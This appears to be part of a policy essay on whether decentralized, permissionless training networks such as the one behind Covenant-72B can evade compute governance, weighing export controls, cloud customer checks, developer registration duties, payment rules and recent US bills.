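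Many peers probably rent their machines, which gives cloud companies a record of who paid for what. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said that fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even across several sites. Cloud companies already collect data on how customers use their machines, and a facility of the necessary size would be hard to build in secret.

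This reasoning is convincing for frontier models. By the same arithmetic, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would need more than 140,000 Covenant-type peers, or over a million B200s. The reasoning is less convincing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, whose 280 servers could fit into existing buildings in dozens of countries without new cables. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for training a frontier model across ordinary computers. Covenant-72B doesn't refute this, since it was far from the frontier, but it shows that models several years behind the frontier can be trained over the internet on servers.

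A permissionless run also has to be public, because the organiser must tell strangers where to find the software, what hardware they need and how they will be paid. Lidin and colleagues' paper lists its nine authors, their employers and an email address, and the blockchain they used is open to anyone. Officials could have learned about the run from the project's announcements. They could also have put pressure on the operator, the largest validator or the storage company, if they had legal authority over them.

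Regulators might still struggle if the organisers lived in a country that refused to cooperate, but the same problem arises with an ordinary data centre abroad. Decentralization makes it worse only if training can continue without its organisers, and nobody continued joint training on Subnet 3 after Covenant AI left.

For now, these networks pose little threat to compute governance, mostly because their models are weak. Epoch AI concluded more generally that decentralized projects limit which models regulators can control through large data centres. If a government banned some kind of model but monitored only data centres, people could still use these networks to train any such model within the networks' capabilities.

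Permissionless training could in principle escape compute governance, but the models it can produce are currently weak. The best decentralized pretraining run produced a model roughly on the level of GPT-3.5, while anyone can download far better open models that companies trained in their own data centres. Rules on training can't remove those models from circulation. Decentralized training would begin to matter for compute governance if companies stopped releasing open models, or if decentralized networks trained better ones.

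### Company clusters and secret runs

Discussions of this subject often use "decentralized training" to mean a large company spreading one run over several of its own sites, which is the main topic of Transformer's article. Kryś and colleagues propose calling this "distributed" training and keeping "decentralised" for runs on computers that a community contributes, because the two raise different problems for regulators.

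Epoch AI studied the company case using a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. It found that the run was technically feasible and that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In 100 days the sites could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times California's threshold.

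Such a company would not escape notice. Even its smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, and it would be one of the richest companies in the world, with a legal department and customers to lose. But a badly written legal definition could leave its sites out. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), an earlier US bill, defines a covered data centre as "physically co-located machines" with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites could do about 6 × 10²⁰, so all of them would qualify. If a company used many smaller sites, though, each might fall below the threshold even if their combined capacity far exceeded it. A rule based on a training run's total compute would avoid this problem.

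The same definition would not cover a permissionless network at all. A Covenant-72B peer is rated at about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second with 8-bit arithmetic, roughly 1/3,000 of the bill's figure, and the peers are in different places.

A state or group might instead train a model in secret. Kryś and colleagues discuss "compute structuring", in which someone divides a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. They think the new training methods make this much more feasible than before, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. The public runs are poor evidence either way. They show that the training methods work, and a secret group could learn those methods from the same papers. But it could not advertise for peers, publish a dashboard or reward strangers with an exchange-traded coin, so it would have to own or rent the chips itself. It would lose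 the main advantage of a permissionless network, which is that other people supply the hardware.

A state has less need of permissionless training, because it can build data centres on its own territory and exempt itself from its own laws. The supply of chips limits what it can train, so the most relevant evidence is about smuggling and export rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. The case involved large shipments through a commercial buyer, not cryptocurrency or training over the internet.

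### What regulators could do, and what it would cost

Governments already restrict who can buy advanced chips, and could also track where the chips go. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require a licence to export or re-export certain chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay useful, because new decentralized training methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need. They suggest that governments could also base the controls on memory speed and the links between chips inside a server, which still matter even if the links between servers no longer do.

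Tracking detects large diversions better than small ones. One US export rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. By rated speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would need about 5,200 of them, or 0.6% of the total. A tracking system would have to be very accurate to detect a diversion that small.

A rule requiring owners to register every server as powerful as one training peer, and to report its use, would cover many harmless owners. One Covenant-72B peer has about the computing power of 18 H100s. In late 2025, owners outside the five largest held the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, enough for about 250,000 servers of that size. Universities, hospitals and small companies own or rent such machines for ordinary research, so the burden would fall almost entirely on people who have never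 joined a training network.

Checks by cloud companies, usually called "know your customer" checks, a term borrowed from banking, would cost less because these firms already bill their customers and monitor their machines. But a single peer looks like any other customer renting one server. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 280 peers, each would contribute about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, below even the EU's lowest threshold. A cloud company could recognise the run only by combining its records with those of its competitors. Heim and Pilz's case also relies on governments arranging this kind of exchange, and Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly. Sharing such records can also reveal unpublished research and business plans. That risk would hardly be justified for openly announced runs, because the organisers already publish most of what an official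 would want to know.

Duties on developers fit these runs better. A government could require anyone who starts a run, or who controls its software and selects the contributors, to register the run and test the model once it passes a certain size. This rule would cover the people who make the decisions but not the owners of single servers. Lawmakers would have to specify that computing power contributed by strangers counts towards the organiser's total, and decide whether a developer without revenue can be exempt from the stricter duties.

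The newest US bills would be awkward to apply to a permissionless run, because they assume that a company keeps its model to itself until release. Hashim and colleagues describe three of them, none of which is law:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
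- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

In the Covenant-72B run, every peer held the complete model from the first round, and Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints, so no evaluator could have tested the finished model before strangers had it. A rule for such runs would have to require tests during training, for example each time the total compute doubled, and give someone the power to halt the run if the results were alarming. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Halting a run would still leave every peer with the latest checkpoint. Pluralis could comply more easily, because it alone holds all the parts of its models.

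Regulators could also target payments by requiring whoever issues or distributes a coin to withhold it from unregistered training runs above a certain size. This might work well against a network like Covenant-72B's, whose peers each had costs of around $1,200 a day. It would not have affected Pluralis-8B, which paid contributors no coins. On Bittensor, it's also unclear who the responsible issuer would be, and a broad rule would burden the many subnets that have nothing to do with training.

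Lawmakers could instead lower the thresholds to cover the networks' present models. This would burden open research more than any other option. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover DCLM-Baseline-7B, which a research project trained to show the value of well-chosen text. When the EU's guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that scale and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Light duties, like those in the EU, may be acceptable for so many models. Licences and mandatory outside tests would probably stop much of the academic work and do little for safety, because better models are already free to download.

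Rules based on a model's measured abilities make more sense. The EU can already designate models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover a small network that unexpectedly produced a dangerous model. But someone has to test the model first, and its weights may be public by then.

Any of these measures would also restrict a technology with possible benefits. Kryś and colleagues mention that decentralized training could let hospitals or companies train a shared model without handing over private data, and could reduce the concentration of power in a few firms. They recommend judging decentralized training by the risk it adds to what already exists. They write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind the frontier while defences improve.
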